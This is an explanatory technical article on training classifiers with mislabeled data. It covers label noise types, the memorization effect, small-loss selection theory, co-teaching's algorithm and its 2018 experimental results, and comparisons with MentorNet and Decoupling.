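# Co-teaching and noisy cross-validation: selecting likely-clean training examples when labels contain errors

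## Wrong labels and the idea of training on a selected subset

Co-teaching and noisy cross-validation are methods for training a neural network on data in which some of the labels are wrong. They are used in supervised classification, where a network learns from examples labelled with their class to predict the class of new ones. Both methods leave the labels unchanged. They use a network's behaviour to guess which examples are labelled correctly, then train only, or mainly, on those.

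Large data sets contain wrong labels mostly because correct ones are expensive. Many collectors of images pay untrained crowdworkers small sums to label them, or take the label from the web page or search query that led to the picture. Clothing1M contains about a million photographs from shopping sites. Its makers searched the text around each picture for the names of 14 garments and, if exactly one appeared, used it as the label. WebVision contains about 2.4 million images found by searching Google and Flickr for 1,000 categories. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (Li and Zhu, 2024) gives estimates of 38.5% wrong labels for Clothing1M and about 20% for WebVision. Careful labeling reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. For ANIMAL-10N, 15 people with an hour's training sorted pictures of easily confused animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs, and still got about 8% wrong. Not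 all errors come from cheap labour. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (Brodley and Friedl, 1999) lists data-entry slips, subjective judgements such as the severity of a disease, and cases where the labeler lacks the information to decide, for instance because a doctor cannot run the test that would settle a diagnosis.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, measured how often crowd workers mislabel images. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes with known correct labels. Three different people labeled each image. A single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote of the three reduced this to 9.03%. When the researchers deliberately chose a wrong label wherever any of the three workers had given one, 40.21% of the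 labels were wrong.

### Kinds of label noise

A clean example is a training example whose given label is its true label. In a mislabeled example the two differ, and the noise rate, written ε, is the share of training examples that are mislabeled. The noise rate leaves open where the wrong labels go. That information sits in the transition matrix T, a table whose entry T_ij is the probability that an example of true class i carries label j. The diagonal entries are the probabilities of a correct label, and each row adds up to 1. With four classes and a noise rate of 30%, the row for cats might look like either of these:

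| Label on a picture of a cat | cat | dog | truck | automobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric noise | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Asymmetric noise | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

With symmetric noise, wrong labels are spread evenly over all the other classes, so with c classes and a noise rate of ε, every off-diagonal entry of the transition matrix is ε/(c − 1). With asymmetric noise, mislabeled examples from a given class all get the same wrong label. A common form is pair flipping, in which the classes have a fixed order and mislabeled examples from each class get the label of the next one.

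The difference matters a good deal because a learner has to distinguish the right label from the most common wrong one. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) compares two cases with five classes. Under symmetric noise at 50%, half the examples of a class carry the right label and only 12.5% carry any one wrong label, a lead of 37.5 points. Under pair flipping at 45%, the lead shrinks to 10 points, although fewer labels are wrong. Past 50% pair flipping, the wrong label is more common than the right one, and no method can recover the right one without some further assumption.

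Both of these models apply the same error probabilities to every image of a cat. Under instance-dependent noise, the probability of an error varies with the example itself: a blurred truck seen head-on may often be labeled "automobile", while a sharp side view of a truck almost never is. Human errors depend on the example in this way. In the CIFAR-10 labels that Wei and colleagues collected, annotators confused trucks and automobiles in roughly 25–30% of cases and mistook animals mostly for other animals. Other errors were rare and evenly spread, so the average matrix was a mixture of the symmetric and asymmetric kinds. They then divided the images of each true class into five clusters of similar pictures and computed a separate row of T for each cluster. If errors depended only on the class, the five rows would match apart from chance variation. They did match for artificial noise with the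 same average matrix, but not for the human labels, where a statistical test put the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at about 10⁻³⁶.

Some of these errors are debatable. In CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, several pictures show a man holding a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", but workers tended to write "man", which counts as a wrong label.

### What a network learns first

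A network's loss on an example measures how far its output is from the given label. The usual choice, cross-entropy loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to that label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. A mini-batch is a small random group of training examples, often a hundred or so. The training program computes the average loss on each mini-batch, then adjusts the network's weights to lower it. An epoch is one full pass through the training set.

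The loss is computed from the given label, whether or not it is correct, so a mislabeled example pulls the weights in the wrong direction. A large network can fit the mislabeled examples completely, along with the clean ones. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. An Inception network, a common image classifier of the time, still reached 100% accuracy on its training labels, but only 9.78% on test images, about the same as guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, another Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. When only some of the labels were corrupted, the networks still fitted all the training labels, and test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels.

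That result concerned the end of training, while Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, studied the order in which networks learn examples. They trained a network for a single epoch from each of 100 random starting points and found that, on real data, many examples were classified correctly every time and others incorrectly every time. On random data, examples differed much less in how often they were classified correctly. Real data therefore contain easy examples, which fit patterns that many others share, and a network learns these almost at once. With random labels on 20% to 80% of the training set, accuracy on held-out, correctly labeled images peaked before accuracy on the training set was high, then fell as the network fitted the noise. Researchers call this tendency to learn shared patterns before individual wrong labels the memorization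 effect.

In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained a small network on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, after giving 40% of the digits a wrong label at random. Test accuracy peaked at 96.5% near epoch 5 and fell to 65.9% by epoch 200. At epoch 5, the network predicted the true class for 95.7% of the mislabeled digits and the wrong label it had been trained on for at most 3%. It reproduced half of the wrong labels around epoch 20 and 98% by the end. Heavier noise lowered the whole accuracy curve but didn't change its shape. With 80% wrong labels, accuracy peaked at 86.3% and ended at 20.0%. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) also reports a rise and fall in test accuracy for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with accuracy on the given labels approaching 100% as test accuracy declined.

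After a network's test accuracy peaks, but before it memorises the wrong labels in its training set, its predictions disagree with most of them. Sample selection depends on this period. In Co-teaching (Han and colleagues), two networks use it to pick low-loss examples for each other. *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2019) introduces noisy cross-validation, which keeps an example if its label matches the prediction of a network that was not trained on it.

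The effect is robust across image classifiers, but it has been observed under particular ways of training and has exceptions. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes language models trained on additions, some with wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The models first learned to give the correct answer, 5485, and by step 4,000 they did the same for nearly all the corrupted sums. They began to reproduce the wrong answers only after step 5,000. This is the usual order, but the models also ended with near-perfect accuracy on new sums, so memorising wrong labels does not always ruin what a network has learned.

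In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks on arithmetic with remainders using full-batch training, in which each weight update uses the entire training set. Accuracy rose slightly earlier on mislabeled examples than on clean ones, the reverse of the usual order, and the same happened on MNIST. Liu and Lu suggest that a mislabeled example can affect the weights more than a clean one under these conditions. Co-teaching uses mini-batches, so the finding is not direct evidence against it, but it does show that networks don't always learn clean examples first. Human labeling errors are a more immediate concern. Wei and colleagues found that networks memorized them more easily than artificial errors with the same transition matrix, probably because people mislabel pictures that really are ambiguous.

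### Measuring a selection

A selector is the model, or the rule applied to a model's output, used to choose which examples to keep. Two measures of its performance are label precision, the share of selected examples that are clean, and label recall, the share of all clean examples that are selected.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 images are mislabeled, which leaves 700 clean ones, and that a selector keeps 600 images, of which 560 are clean. Label precision is 560/600, or 93.3%, and label recall is 560/700, or 80%. The noise rate has dropped from 30% in the full set to 6.7% in the selected one, at a cost of 140 good images. Other selections from the same 1,000 images show why one number will not do:

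| Selection | Images kept | Clean among them | Label precision | Label recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The selector above | 600 | 560 | 93.3% | 80% |
| Keep everything | 1,000 | 700 | 70% | 100% |
| 600 images at random (on average) | 600 | 420 | 70% | 60% |
| Only the ten safest images | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.4% |

Ten images whose labels are certain to be correct have perfect precision but are useless as a training set. Keeping every image gives perfect recall without removing any wrong labels. Precision and recall together can still mislead, since both are averages. The 140 lost images might be a representative sample of the 700, or they might include nearly every truck. Chen and colleagues also define both measures for each class, which would reveal such a loss.

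Precision also depends on how noisy the original data were. The selector above keeps 80% of clean images and 40 of the 300 mislabeled ones, or 13.3%. At the same rates, on 1,000 images with 600 mislabeled, it would keep 320 clean images and 80 mislabeled ones, and its precision would fall to 80%. This makes it hard to compare precision figures from experiments with different noise rates.

Computing either number requires the true labels, which are missing in practice. Most experiments therefore start from a data set with trustworthy labels and corrupt those labels according to a chosen transition matrix, as Han and colleagues did.

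### Other remedies, and two ancestors

Selection is one of several responses to label noise. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) sorted 62 methods into five groups. Label correction keeps the doubtful example and changes its label, for instance by blending the given label with the model's prediction, as the method in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) does. A robust loss function keeps both the example and its label but limits how much a badly fitting label can affect the weights. Methods that estimate the transition matrix T train the network to predict the true class, pass that prediction through T, and compare the result with the given label. Han and colleagues object that T is hard to estimate accurately when there are many classes. With 100 classes, T has 10,000 entries. Selection doesn't require T, but it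 discards data.

Finding likely label errors and training on the remaining examples is an idea older than deep learning. Brodley and Friedl split a training set into parts, trained several learning algorithms on all but one part, and used the resulting classifiers to predict the labels of the part left out. Each classifier marked an example as mislabeled if its prediction differed from the given label. After repeating this for every part, they used a filter to remove the suspected errors and trained a final classifier on the rest. This improved accuracy on five data sets at noise levels up to 30%.

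Brodley and Friedl also analyzed filters in which several classifiers vote on whether an example is mislabeled. A majority filter discards an example if more than half of the classifiers mark it as mislabeled, and a consensus filter discards it only if all of them do. If three classifiers each misjudge 20% of clean examples and 20% of mislabeled ones, and their errors are independent, the majority filter discards about 10% of the clean examples and keeps about 10% of the mislabeled ones. The consensus filter discards under 1% of the clean examples but keeps 49% of the mislabeled ones. Brodley and Friedl therefore recommended consensus when data are scarce and majority voting when they are plentiful. They also recognized two problems that voting doesn't solve. A correct but unusual example looks much like an error, and if one faulty process labeled all the data, a classifier can predict its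 systematic mistakes on examples it has never seen.

The other ancestor is co-training, which Blum and Mitchell introduced in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (1998) to deal with a shortage of labels. In one example, they wanted to recognise the home pages of university staff but had only a few labeled web pages and many unlabeled ones. They trained one learner on the words on each page and another on the words in the links pointing to it. Each learner then labeled new pages for the other to train on. Blum and Mitchell proved that this can turn a weak predictor into an accurate one if either kind of evidence is enough by itself and the two are independent given the class. Independence matters because it makes one learner's mistakes reach the other as random noise, with no pattern to learn. Co-teaching also uses two learners that supply each other's training data, but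 both of its networks see the same images with the same given labels, and in the experiments of Han and colleagues they differ only in their random starting weights.

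## Small loss as a sign of a correct label

Small-loss selection keeps the examples with the lowest loss on their given labels. It works only if clean examples tend to have lower losses than mislabeled ones. The memorization effect makes this plausible early in training, but it does not show how much label noise is too much or which examples' losses can fairly be compared. Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, answered both questions for an ideal network with unlimited training data and enough flexibility to fit any pattern. They assumed that every example has one true class and that the probability of each wrong label depends only on that class.

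### The losses of an ideal network

Suppose 70% of cat pictures are labeled "cat" and 30% are labeled "dog", and nothing in a picture indicates which label it got. A model minimizes its average loss on these pictures by giving cat a probability of 0.7 and dog a probability of 0.3, which results in an average loss of 0.61. A more confident output of 0.9 and 0.1 has a lower loss on the pictures labeled "cat" but a much higher loss on those labeled "dog", so its average loss is 0.76.

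The same reasoning applies to any class. If a network assigns probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the possible labels for every example of class i, its average loss on those examples is −Σⱼ T_ij ln pⱼ, which is smallest when every pⱼ equals T_ij. The ideal network therefore outputs row i of the transition matrix for every example of class i, whatever its given label, and its loss on an example labelled k is −ln T_ik.

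Take two pictures labeled "dog", one of a dog and one of a cat. The loss on the first depends on how often dogs get the label "dog", and the loss on the second on how often cats do. The clean example has the lower loss if dogs get the label more often than cats. Gui and colleagues' Theorem 1 assumes diagonal dominance, which means that each diagonal entry of T exceeds every other entry in its row and in its column. The column condition ensures that a clean example always has a lower loss than a mislabeled one with the same given label. This condition would fail if 45% of cats carried the label "dog" but only 40% of dogs did, and the mislabeled cat would then have the lower loss. The row condition makes the true class the network's top prediction, even for mislabeled examples.

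A real network only approximates these outputs, and Theorem 2 gives the error it can make before the order breaks down. Let δ be the largest difference between any of its output probabilities and the ideal one. At worst, the network gives the clean example's label a probability that is δ too low and the mislabeled example's label one that is δ too high. The clean example still has the lower loss if δ is less than (T_kk − T_ik)/2, half the gap between the two entries. With ten classes, the numbers are:

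| Noise | Loss, clean example | Loss, mislabeled example | Tolerance for δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 50% | 0.69 | 2.89 | 0.22 |
| Symmetric, 80% | 1.61 | 2.42 | 0.06 |
| Pair flipping, 20% | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.30 |
| Pair flipping, 45% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

Pair flipping at 45% leaves more labels correct than symmetric noise at 50%, yet it tolerates less than a quarter as much error. The tolerance under symmetric noise is nearly as small only when the noise reaches about 80%. This smaller tolerance makes asymmetric noise harder for small-loss selection. The network learns to give the one common wrong label a high probability, so the loss on that label is not much higher than the loss on the correct one.

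*LiLAW* (2025), which presents a method for weighting training examples, points out that diagonal dominance can hold even when more than half of a class's labels are wrong, if the errors are spread over many other classes. With ten classes, it holds for symmetric noise up to 90%, but for pair flipping only up to 50%. In Gui and colleagues' experiments, selection failed once pair flipping reached 50%.

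*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) also reports a failure at very high noise. It tested co-teaching with instance-dependent noise on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes. At 50% noise, most clean examples had lower losses than the mislabeled ones, and the method selected well. At 90%, mislabeled examples had small losses too, and selection failed. Ma and colleagues attribute this to rapid overfitting. The theory gives a further reason. If 90% of a class's labels are wrong and there are only eight possible wrong labels, at least one of them must be more common than the right one.

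The condition is hard to check on a real data set because T is unknown and methods for estimating T often assume dominance, in which case their estimates can't be used as evidence for it. For example, *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) assumes that each label is more likely on examples of its own class than on examples of any other class, which is the column condition of Theorem 1.

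### Ranking within each label

Theorem 1 compares only examples with the same given label. Across different labels, the order can be wrong even for an ideal network and a matrix that satisfies the condition everywhere. In the matrix below, annotators often mislabel cats as any of the other classes, never mislabel dogs, and often confuse trucks with automobiles:

| True class | Label: cat | dog | truck | automobile |
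|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Dog | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Automobile | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

A correctly labeled cat has a loss of −ln 0.40, or 0.92. A truck labeled "automobile" has a loss of −ln 0.45, or 0.80, so a small-loss selector ranks it as more likely to be correctly labeled than the cat. With 1,000 pictures of each class, 2,500 of the 4,000 labels are correct. A selector that ranks all the pictures together and selects the 2,500 with the lowest losses will keep all 1,000 dogs, the 1,100 correctly labeled trucks and automobiles, and 400 mislabeled trucks and automobiles. Label precision is 84%, but the selection contains no pictures labeled "cat", even though all of those labels are correct. If the selector instead ranks the pictures separately for each given label and keeps the number that are correct in each group, it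 selects exactly the 2,500 correctly labeled pictures.

Gui and colleagues propose this class-by-class ranking. They also average each example's loss over the training epochs, because the loss fluctuates from one epoch to the next. Under 40% "structured" noise, in which annotators confuse similar classes and some classes have more errors than others, co-teaching's label precision was 90.58%. Selecting on the average loss alone gave 91.98%, and adding the class-by-class ranking raised this to 94.96%. Under 40% pair flipping, the three figures were 81.36%, 84.60% and 84.68%, so the ranking added almost nothing. This fits the theory, because pair flipping gives every class the same diagonal entry, so the losses of clean examples are already comparable across classes.

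The remedy needs more information than a single ranking does, because the number of examples to keep for each label depends on the noise rates. Gui and colleagues assumed that they knew these rates. On real data someone would have to estimate them for each class, and a wrong estimate for one class would either keep some of its mislabeled examples or discard some of its clean ones.

Losses can also differ between classes because a finite network trains on fewer examples of rare classes, so its loss on them stays high for longer. The theory does not cover this effect, since an ideal network outputs the right row of T however rare a class is. Ma and colleagues examined DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images in seven classes of very unequal size, with 20% instance-dependent noise. In the largest class, clean examples had clearly lower losses than mislabeled ones. In two of the small classes,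 clean examples had higher losses than most of the mislabeled examples in the data set, and co-teaching discarded all of these clean examples early in training. Ranking within each label should help here too, since it compares each example only with others that carry the same label.

### Two stages of training

Gui and colleagues' ideal network minimises the average loss over unlimited data, so it never memorises a wrong label. A large network trained on a finite data set can memorise every wrong label in that set. Longer training can therefore move its outputs further from the ideal ones, and Theorem 1 does not specify when to stop.

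Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, followed the training of a small two-layer convolutional network that they could analyze exactly. (The lead author is not the Han of *Co-teaching*.) The data have two classes, and each example has two parts. One is a signal shared by all examples of the class, like the wings in pictures of airplanes. The other is random and unique to the example, like the background clutter in a photograph. The researchers flipped a fixed share of the labels at random, less than half in each class, and trained the network on the whole data set at every step.

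They split what the network learns into the same two parts. γ is how strongly it has learned the shared signal, and ρ is how strongly it has learned the random part of a particular example. For a clean example, both parts favor the given label, so the network's score for that label is roughly γ + ρ. For a mislabeled example, the signal favors the other class, so the score for the given label is roughly ρ − γ.

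Most examples are clean, so on balance the examples push γ up, while each ρ grows mainly through its own example. At the end of the first stage, γ is larger than every ρ, so all clean examples have a positive score and all mislabeled ones a negative score. With the loss used here, a score of zero gives a probability of one half and a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Every clean example therefore has a loss of at most ln 2 and every mislabeled example a loss of at least ln 2, so a threshold there separates them perfectly.

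In the second stage, the network already fits the clean examples well, and they have less influence on the weights. The mislabeled examples still have large losses. For a fixed share of them, ρ overtakes γ and the network predicts their wrong labels. Test error is then at least half the smaller of the two flip rates, or 5% if both are 10%. This bound holds for test examples that reuse the random parts of training examples with some fresh noise added. This setup is meant to represent misleading background features.

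The proof is exact but holds only under narrow conditions. The signal must have a particular strength relative to the noise, and the number of dimensions in each part must exceed a large multiple of the square of the number of training examples. Han, Huang and colleagues' simulation still produced both stages with 100 examples and 2,000 dimensions, well short of the 10,000 the square alone requires. They saw a similar pattern in VGG, a standard image classifier, on airplanes and automobiles from CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped. Accuracy on the mislabeled pictures first dropped, then climbed to 100%. The parts of the image that influenced the predictions shifted from wings and car outlines to small pieces of background.

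Even within the theory, nobody can compute in advance when the first stage ends. Han, Huang and colleagues suggest treating the peak in accuracy on held-out data as a sign that it has ended. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026), Boncoraglio and Zdeborová report results that cast doubt on that advice for large networks. They trained networks to distinguish 2,800 cats from 2,800 dogs, and added 1,400 automobiles randomly labeled "cat" or "dog". In small or shallow networks, accuracy on new cats and dogs rose and then fell as the network fitted the automobiles. In larger, deeper networks, accuracy peaked after the network had fitted every random label, and hardly declined afterwards. The same happened when the randomly labeled pictures were themselves cats and dogs.

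*Fisher Rank Inflation* did report a decline for ResNet18, so the outcome may depend on the task and the training method. But if a network's accuracy on new images peaks only after it has fitted all the wrong labels, the peak comes too late for selection by loss, because the losses no longer indicate which training labels are wrong.

Selecting examples in the very first steps can also go wrong. Liu and Lu found that, under full-batch training, a network can fit mislabeled examples before clean ones. On MNIST with 20% wrong labels, this reversal of the usual order was brief. After one epoch, the network predicted the given label for 10.75% of mislabeled digits and 2.89% of clean ones. After two epochs, the figures were 5.71% and 48.09%. Liu and Lu expect the reversal to weaken or disappear with small mini-batches, because the wrong labels in one batch push the weights in a direction that rarely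 helps the network fit the wrong labels in the next.

### Losses in trained networks

In trained networks, loss separates clean from mislabeled examples much less well than either theory predicts. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) measured how well loss identified clean examples in CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise. With a fixed loss threshold, the F-score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, fell from 0.49 at epoch 10 to 0.38 at epoch 30 and 0.29 at epoch 60.

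In *Beyond Small-Loss*, Li and Wang (2026) studied a setting now common in medical imaging. They trained a small classifier on the output of DINOv2, a large pretrained image network whose weights they kept fixed, to recognise eight kinds of skin lesion. Under 40% symmetric noise, an ideal network would have losses of 0.51 on clean examples and 2.86 on mislabeled ones. Li and Wang measured average losses of 1.58 and 2.12, and the two distributions overlapped by 60.7%. The measured gap was clearly much smaller than the ideal one, though the comparison is rough because they gave the classes different weights in the loss.

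Li and Wang conclude that the small-loss criterion fails in this setting, but their selection results support a milder conclusion. Even heavily overlapping loss distributions can differ at the low end, and the lowest losses still helped identify correct labels, although losses in the middle of the ranking were close to useless. With 40% symmetric noise, keeping the 38.9% of examples with the lowest losses gave a label precision of 95.2%. With 40% asymmetric noise, keeping 40.7% gave 82.2%. Keeping about 60%, roughly the share that was actually clean, lowered precision under asymmetric noise to 68.4%, little better than the 60% that random selection would give.

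Gui and colleagues acknowledge that a trained network may satisfy the condition of Theorem 2 for only part of the data. Human labeling errors add a further difficulty because they depend on the picture as well as its class. Each picture then has its own probabilities of receiving each label, and a mislabeled example can have a smaller loss than a correctly labeled one even when both have the same label. Suppose a blurred truck is labeled "truck" with probability 0.45 and gets each other label less often. A boxy automobile is labeled "automobile" with probability 0.52 and "truck" with probability 0.48. The correct label is the most likely one in both cases. Yet if both pictures are labeled "truck", an ideal network has a loss of 0.80 on the real truck and 0.73 on the automobile.

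*Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) addresses this by adding a term to the loss that favors confident predictions. With this term, the best possible network gives the most frequent label for each input a probability of 1, so an ambiguous truck no longer has a higher loss just because it is ambiguous. The paper proves that the method selects exactly the clean examples if correct labels are common enough for every kind of input, but the guarantee again requires a network of unlimited capacity and enough examples.

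## Co-teaching, in which two networks choose examples for each other

In a self-update, a network trains on examples it selected itself, which can reinforce its own mistakes. Suppose it has a low loss on a picture of a cat labeled "dog", so small-loss selection keeps the picture. Training on the picture lowers its loss further, which makes the network more likely to keep it in the next epoch. Han and colleagues designed co-teaching to interrupt this loop. Two networks train side by side using cross-updates, in which each network trains on the examples the other selected.

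### The algorithm

The two networks, A and B, have the same architecture but different random starting weights. They receive the same mini-batches in the same order. For each mini-batch:

1. Both networks compute their loss on every example, using the given labels.
2. Each network ranks the examples by its own loss and selects a share R(T) of them, starting from the lowest.
3. A updates its weights on B's selection, and B updates its weights on A's.

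Only the choice of examples passes between the networks. Training produces two finished classifiers.

The share that each network keeps follows a schedule:

R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/T_k, 1)

Here T is the epoch number, not the transition matrix. The share of examples kept shrinks steadily until epoch T_k and then stays at 1 − τ, so co-teaching eventually drops a share τ of the examples. Han and colleagues set T_k to 10 and τ to the true noise rate ε. They reason that the memorization effect makes it safe to train on nearly all examples in the first epochs, the warm-up, as long as the mislabeled ones are dropped before the networks start to memorize them.

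Take a mini-batch of 128 images at a noise rate of 45%. A typical one has 70 clean examples and 58 mislabeled ones. With τ = 0.45, each network keeps the following numbers of images, rounded down:

| Epoch | R(T) | Images kept | Images dropped | Label precision if the ranking were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.955 | 122 | 6 | 57% |
| 5 | 0.775 | 99 | 29 | 71% |
| 10 and after | 0.55 | 70 | 58 | 100% |

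Even a perfect ranking would therefore let many wrong labels through during the warm-up. The formula also drops a few images in epoch 1, although Han and colleagues write that the first epoch should use them all. Cleanlab, a software library for finding label errors, includes a version of co-teaching that does use them all in the first epoch. It then increases the share it drops in equal steps, reaching the full share in the tenth epoch.

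Co-teaching keeps 70 images from every later mini-batch, but not every mini-batch has 70 clean ones. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) criticises the method for this, as did a reviewer of the original paper. In random batches of 128, the number of clean images has a standard deviation of about 5.6. If a batch has only 64, at least six of the 70 selected images must be mislabeled. Even a perfect ranking would select an average of about two mislabeled images per batch, which limits label precision to about 97%. With batches of 32, the limit would be about 95%. The objection is correct, but at these batch sizes the loss is small compared with the errors in the ranking.

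### The argument for exchanging selections

Suppose network A wrongly selects the picture of a cat labeled "dog". Network B then trains on it, and B's loss on the picture falls. A trains on the picture only if B selects it, so A's mistake does not directly lower A's own loss on it. The mistake can still affect A indirectly if B selects the picture later.

Han and colleagues expect this to happen less often than in a self-updating network. Different starting weights lead to different decision boundaries, so the two networks should be good at filtering out different errors. A network still learning shared patterns should also be slow to fit a single odd label from its partner. They compare the exchange to students checking each other's exam papers, because people find it hard to see their own errors.

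This makes the loop longer but does not remove it, since an error can still travel from A to B and back. The argument also holds only if the networks make different mistakes. If both have a low loss on a blurred truck labeled "automobile", both select it and pass it to each other, and the result is the same as with self-updates. Whether two networks trained on the same batches stay different enough is an empirical question.

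The proof behind co-training doesn't apply to co-teaching, because it needs two independent kinds of evidence and both co-teaching networks see the same image. Blum and Mitchell pointed out that unlabeled data may be of no use if the two kinds are always identical. Unlike co-training, co-teaching starts without trusted labels and depends on the memorization effect. In the published NeurIPS 2018 reviews of the paper, one reviewer asked for a theoretical analysis like the one for co-training, which Han and colleagues left to future work.

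### MentorNet and Decoupling

Two earlier methods each contain part of co-teaching. In *MentorNet*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) trained an image classifier under the supervision of a second network, which weights each training example using its loss, its label and how far training has progressed. In the strongest version, the supervising network first learns to recognize mislabeled examples from 5,000 CIFAR-10 images whose true labels are known.

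Han and colleagues compared co-teaching with self-paced MentorNet, a simpler version of MentorNet that needs no trusted labels. Self-paced learning keeps an example only if its loss is below a threshold. In effect, a single network trains on the small-loss examples it selects itself, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of exchanging examples between two networks. It doesn't show how co-teaching compares with the stronger version of MentorNet, which uses a trained supervisor. When Jiang and colleagues replaced 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, a large network reached 69% accuracy with ordinary training, 85% with self-paced learning and 89% with the trained supervisor. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 45%, 55% and 68%.

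Another difference is that self-paced learning in its original form starts with the easiest examples and raises the threshold to admit harder ones, while co-teaching starts with nearly all the examples and keeps fewer as training continues.

Decoupling, a method from 2017, already used two networks. Both train only on examples for which their predictions differ, which concentrates training on undecided cases. This selection rule ignores the given label, so if both networks recognise a cat, they skip the picture whether it is labelled "cat" or "dog". Han and colleagues argue that wrong labels are spread over the whole data set, so the examples on which the networks disagree include many of them. In their MNIST experiments, Decoupling's label precision was no better than that of training on every example.

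### The 2018 experiments

Han and colleagues corrupted the labels of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in three ways: pair flipping at 45%, symmetric noise at 50% and symmetric noise at 20%. All methods used a nine-layer convolutional network, trained for 200 epochs in mini-batches of 128. The researchers ran every experiment five times and measured accuracy on correctly labeled test images, averaged over the last ten epochs. The loss correction method in the table relies on a transition matrix estimated from an ordinary trained network.

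| Data and noise | Standard training | Loss correction | Decoupling | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pair 45% | 56.52% | 0.24% | 58.03% | 80.88% | 87.63% |
| MNIST, symmetric 50% | 66.05% | 79.61% | 81.15% | 90.05% | 91.32% |
| MNIST, symmetric 20% | 94.05% | 98.80% | 95.70% | 96.70% | 97.25% |
| CIFAR-10, pair 45% | 49.50% | 6.61% | 48.80% | 58.14% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 48.87% | 59.83% | 51.49% | 71.10% | 74.02% |
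| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 76.25% | 84.55% | 80.44% | 80.76% | 82.32% |
| CIFAR-100, pair 45% | 31.99% | 1.60% | 26.05% | 31.60% | 34.81% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 25.21% | 41.04% | 25.80% | 39.00% | 41.37% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | 47.55% | 61.87% | 44.52% | 52.13% | 54.23% |

Co-teaching had the highest accuracy in all six settings with heavy noise. Its largest lead over MentorNet, more than 14 points, was on CIFAR-10 with pair flipping. On CIFAR-100 with the same noise, it beat both MentorNet and standard training by only about three points.

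With 20% symmetric noise, loss correction was better on all three data sets, by 7.6 points on CIFAR-100. It trains on every example, and the transition matrix is presumably easier to estimate when most labels are correct. Under pair flipping it did very badly. Guessing among ten classes would give 10%, so a score of 0.24% means the network was systematically wrong. Han and colleagues attribute this to bad estimates of the matrix. One likely error is swapping the correct label with the most common wrong one, which is easy when their shares are 55% and 45%.

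Averaging over the last ten epochs makes co-teaching's lead over standard training look larger, because the standard networks' accuracy peaked much higher early in training. Stopping near that peak would have given a smaller gap.

The main result is easy to reproduce. Han and colleagues list an accuracy of 72.85% for CIFAR-10 with 45% pair flipping on their code page. *Cooperative Learning for Noisy Supervision* (2021) reports 72.74% for co-teaching and 49.73% for standard training.

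### Equal precision, unequal accuracy

On MNIST with pair flipping, co-teaching selected cleaner examples than MentorNet. With symmetric noise, the two methods had about the same label precision, but co-teaching was more accurate by 1.27 points at 50% noise and 0.55 points at 20%. These gains are small but several times larger than the variation that Han and colleagues report for either method. They attribute the gains to the different learning abilities of the two networks.

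Label recall can't explain the difference if both methods keep the same number of examples, because equal precision then means an equal number of clean examples. The cause must be which examples the methods keep or how training uses them. A self-updating network may select the same mislabeled digits epoch after epoch until it memorizes them. Two networks that make different mistakes would pass each other a more varied set of wrong labels, so each wrong label would be repeated less often. The clean examples could also differ, for instance if one method keeps more unusual digits. Han and colleagues did not track individual examples, so their results don't show which of these happened. They do show that label precision alone doesn't determine how good the final classifier is.

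### Choosing how much to drop

The experiments gave co-teaching the exact noise rate, which nobody knows for a real data set. Two of the three reviewers objected to this, and one asked what a wrong value of τ would do. The final paper tests this on MNIST. The table below gives the results for 45% pair flipping and the best selection that each value of τ would allow from a mini-batch with 70 clean and 58 mislabeled images.

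| τ | Images kept after epoch 10 | Highest possible label precision | Highest possible label recall | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5ε | 99 | 71% | 100% | 66.74% |
| 0.75ε | 84 | 83% | 100% | 77.86% |
| ε | 70 | 100% | 100% | 87.63% |
| 1.25ε | 56 | 100% | 80% | 97.89% |
| 1.5ε | 41 | 100% | 59% | 69.47% |

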